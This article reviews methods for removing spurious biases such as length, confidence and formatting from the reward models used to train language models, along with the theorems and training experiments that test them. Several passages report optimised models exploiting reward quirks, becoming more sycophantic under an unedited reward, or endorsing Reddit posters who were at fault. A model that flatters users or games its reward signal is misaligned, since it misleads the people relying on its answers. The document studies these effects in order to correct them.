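Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing after that. If every audited answer has fewer than 300 words, the measured reliance on length is one point per 100 words, and subtracting it makes the reward independent of length on those answers. But a 600-word answer then scores 3 points less than an equally good 300-word one. The audit can't detect this penalty on answers over 300 words because it included none that long.

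The formula also pools all prompts, so it includes differences between prompts that don't affect training. Lamparth and colleagues give a second version that first subtracts each prompt's average from the reward and from the traits, much as a regression with a constant for each task does.

### How a repair can turn out

A repair is classified by comparing two ideally optimised models, one trained with the original reward and one with the edited reward. The classification depends on whether the models differ in true quality and in the average amount of any other spurious trait. A trait is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it, given the other traits.

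| True quality | Other spurious traits unchanged | Another spurious trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction solves the problem, or the trait may have carried some real information about quality, in which case a weaker correction generally doesn't help. A developer can try several strengths to tell which. A repair may also have no effect because the trained model hardly exploited the trait. The outcome can depend on the data used to estimate reliance on the trait. For example, a correction based on human ratings may succeed where one based on an LLM judge's ratings fails.

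The labels count any change in another spurious trait as contamination, even a welcome one. If a length correction improved the answers and also made them less flattering, it would be labeled a contaminated success. The classification also uses averages, as the paper acknowledges, so a model that became more confident on half the questions and less confident by the same amount on the other half would show no change. Reporting the direction of each change and the spread of each trait avoids both problems.

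### Why audit scores cannot distinguish the outcomes

According to the paper's main theorem, no score calculated on the audit distribution alone can distinguish between success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the original reward, the edited reward, every listed trait and the true quality of every audited response. The theorem applies to accuracy on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, pairwise win rates and linear reliance.

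The proof holds the audit, the reward model and the repair fixed and changes only the starting model. In a simple case, responses vary in length, confidence and accuracy, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. True quality depends only on accuracy, but the reward also includes $a$ points for each unit of length and some bonus for confidence. The repair removes the length bonus.

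Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's responses, and $\rho_q$ the correlation between length and accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. If $\beta$ is again the strength of the optimisation, deleting the length bonus changes the optimised model's averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\beta a \rho_c, \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\beta a \rho_q.$$

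A bonus for length also increases whatever tends to accompany length, and deleting the bonus reverses that effect. With $\beta a = 1$, four starting models produce four different outcomes:

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
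| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The audited responses are identical in all four cases, so every audit score is identical too.

The formal framework assumes that rewards and traits are bounded, that no trait duplicates a combination of others, and that each trait can vary while the others stay the same. Real traits satisfy the last condition only roughly, because a five-word answer can't contain 50 bold phrases. The framework also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which practical algorithms only approximate.

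The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the audited responses come from somewhere other than the starting model, as they do in public benchmarks. An auditor who samples responses from the model about to be trained can measure the correlations in the table directly. In principle, the auditor can also estimate the optimised model's averages by weighting the sampled responses to each prompt in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$. This works for mild optimisation, but the estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimisation because a few responses get nearly all the weight.

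Scores based only on rankings also miss the scale of the rewards, even if the starting model is known. Doubling every reward leaves all accuracy figures and win rates unchanged, but it affects training in the same way as doubling $\beta$. Repairs usually change the spread of the rewards, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale before and after a repair.

A companion theorem shows that an auditor can identify the outcome by also measuring true quality and the other spurious traits in responses from both optimised models. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure. The auditor still has only a stand-in for true quality, and can't rule out changes in traits missing from the list.

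### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues then tested for bias substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 600 steps with rewards from Skywork-V2-8B. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response and ran each setting with four random seeds.

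| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

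Confidence may have risen because hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models also often prefer confident answers anyway. But the experiment doesn't show that higher confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the length penalty may have harmed the answers in some other way.

The researchers also chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating it from how much the reward model relied on length. Fein and colleagues tested five recent reward models, including this one, and found that several already gave verbose answers lower scores. The penalty may therefore have created or strengthened a preference for brevity instead of removing a preference for length. The results are good evidence that changing the reward for one trait can change other traits, but weaker evidence about what a carefully estimated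 correction would do.

### Length, sycophancy and published repairs

Bias substitution requires traits that vary together, as length and sycophancy do. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 open-ended responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0).

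When the models instead gave a verdict for or against the poster, the difference was 15.0 characters in the same direction, and the interval included zero. The relationship therefore depends on the question's format. For open-ended advice, a penalty on length could favour responses that take the poster's side, perhaps because disagreement requires more explanation. No such shift appeared in the training run's sycophancy test, but that doesn't rule one out for this kind of advice.

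They also surveyed 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the survey team's own re-tests. Another 12 reported better quality in optimised models but did not track a stated list of other spurious traits. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality after optimisation. None measured confidence in the optimised model's responses. The survey shows that the successes of the 30 repairs are less certain than the papers suggest, but not that the repairs failed.

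### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes just before the final layer turns them into a reward. To find the direction associated with length, they average the activations for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the probe $p$. They then replace each response's activations $h$ with

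$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

which removes the component of $h$ along the probe, and calculate the reward from $h'$.

Their length test compares how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer is concise (171 words on average) and when it is verbose (477 words). The wrong answers averaged 184 words. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, did better when the correct answer was verbose, while several newer ones did worse. The probe reduced the gap in both cases without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

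A second probe was built from answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models preferred plainly stated wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the repair, the models accepted hedged answers more readily, especially on questions where they had originally ranked a wrong answer above the correct one. The method also reduced position bias, but it had little effect on sycophancy or on a preference for particular language models' writing styles.

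The repaired reward models kept their accuracy on RewardBench 2, to within statistical error. That benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, so it can't show what would happen under optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the probe method, later tested the method with best-of-$N$ selection and found that it improved response quality for four of the five reward models. This is encouraging, but the exception shows that stable benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee better responses.

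The same re-test included an earlier method that fits a smooth curve to the relationship between reward and length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, this lowered the average absolute correlation between reward and length, pooled over prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the repair. On grade-school maths problems, all five models ended up with positive correlations. The pooled figure overstates the improvement because selection takes place within prompts, where the bias remained and sometimes changed sign.

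### Fixing neurons at their typical values

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a repair that covers five traits: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The method uses 500 examples to find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly, positively or negatively, with each trait. Whenever the reward model scores a response, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values, so differences in their activations no longer affect the reward.

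CIRM edited about 21,000 neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, but only about 1,900 in the larger FsfairX. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. Based on these results, an auditor would expect CIRM to make little difference to a model trained with FsfairX.

To test this, the researchers had each reward model choose the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. They then trained two language models on the choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a reward during training. The results below are for Llama-3-8B trained on FsfairX's choices. "Smooth curve" is the earlier length correction, and the length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character.

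| FsfairX with | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Smooth curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

The smooth curve raised accuracy by 30 points on the hard comparisons but lowered it by nearly as much on the easy ones, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. It seems to have replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. An auditor who looked only at the hard comparisons would have judged it the best repair by far. But the model trained with it had a slightly lower length-controlled win rate than the one trained with the simple penalty, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation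 test, fell from 7.64 to 7.44.

CIRM improved the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of reward model and language model and the raw win rate in three. But some of these gains are about the size of the standard error, which can reach 1.8 points for a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Average length changed by about 2% at most, so CIRM barely reduced the trained models' verbosity. The main results don't include how often those models used bold text, exclamation marks or the other edited traits, so they can't show whether CIRM reduced or shifted their use.

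Shinoda and colleagues also provide direct evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts training poorly. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 96.6% on RewardBench, compared with 89.1% for the smaller GRM with CIRM. Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.6% when trained on the larger model's choices and 41.9% when trained on the smaller model's. The difference is too small to show that the smaller model was better, but the larger model's lead of more than 7 points on RewardBench brought no visible advantage in training.

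### Editing several traits together

BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, edits only the weights that turn a reward model's final activations into a reward. It covers length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each trait $a$, the method estimates $C_a$, the direction in which the activations vary with the trait, and changes the reward weights $w$ to

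$$w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the reward no longer varies linearly with the method's measure of the trait on the data used for the estimate. The developers choose the $\lambda$ that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than 2 percentage points. For a new dataset, the method ranks the traits by how much they affect rewards there and combines up to four edits. This step uses the new responses but not data on which ones people preferred.

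Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena pairs where people had preferred the shorter response. The Arena test cannot detect overcorrection, because a reward model that always chose the shorter response would get every pair right. The 2-point limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this, but it applies to a different dataset.

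Liu and colleagues went further than most by testing optimised responses for several traits. They used RM-Mistral-7B, one of the reward models that had improved most on the benchmarks, to train two small language models with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the trained models' responses for quality from 1 to 10 and scored them for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, with lower scores being better for those two traits.

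| Language model | Reward used | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward produced shorter and less sycophantic responses than the original, with similar or higher quality. Best-of-$N$ selection with up to 256 candidates also reduced verbosity without a loss of quality. Of the three repairs, this one gives the best evidence that editing the grader carries over to training, but it covers one reward model and the table gives no margins of error. The quality scores also depend on a single LLM judge. The main results don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy,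 both of which worsened under the length penalty. A small loss of accuracy in confident, concise answers could easily go unnoticed in a general quality rating.

### Re-auditing on optimised responses

A developer can first re-test an edited grader with best-of-$N$ selection, which requires no training. For each prompt, the starting model generates a pool of, say, 64 responses. The original and edited graders each choose a winner from the same pool, so the edit is the only systematic reason for the winners to differ. Repeating the selection on smaller subsets of the pool shows whether a trait becomes more common among the winners as selection gets stronger.

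The auditor then compares the two sets of winners on the repaired trait, several other traits, and correctness or another measure of quality that doesn't come from the grader. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two starting models from different families. The auditor should also track any trait that correlates with the repaired one in the starting model's responses, since such traits are the most likely to change with it.

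A statistically insignificant change does not show that a trait stayed the same. If the change in sycophancy is 1 percentage point with a 95% interval from −5 to 7, the edit may have raised sycophancy by an amount that matters. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a change is acceptable and use enough prompts for the interval to exclude anything larger.

Comparing the grader's scores among the winners would understate its preferences, because every winner has a high score. Suppose the responses in each pool are equally good, their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the grader adds half a point for a trait. Among winners from pools of 16, those with the trait would score only about 0.15 points higher than those without it. In a best-of-$N$ test, the auditor should therefore measure how common each trait is among the winners, and use unselected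 responses to measure $\Delta$.

Best-of-$N$ can choose only from responses that the starting model already writes, while training can gradually produce new ones. A short training run with each version of the grader, repeated with several seeds, tests whether it does. The auditor can sample responses from the trained models, match them on task and primary score, and measure the edited grader's preferences for all the traits again. If another preference has become important, the developer has to edit the grader again and repeat the test with responses from a newly optimised model, because the earlier responses reflect only what the previous grader encouraged.
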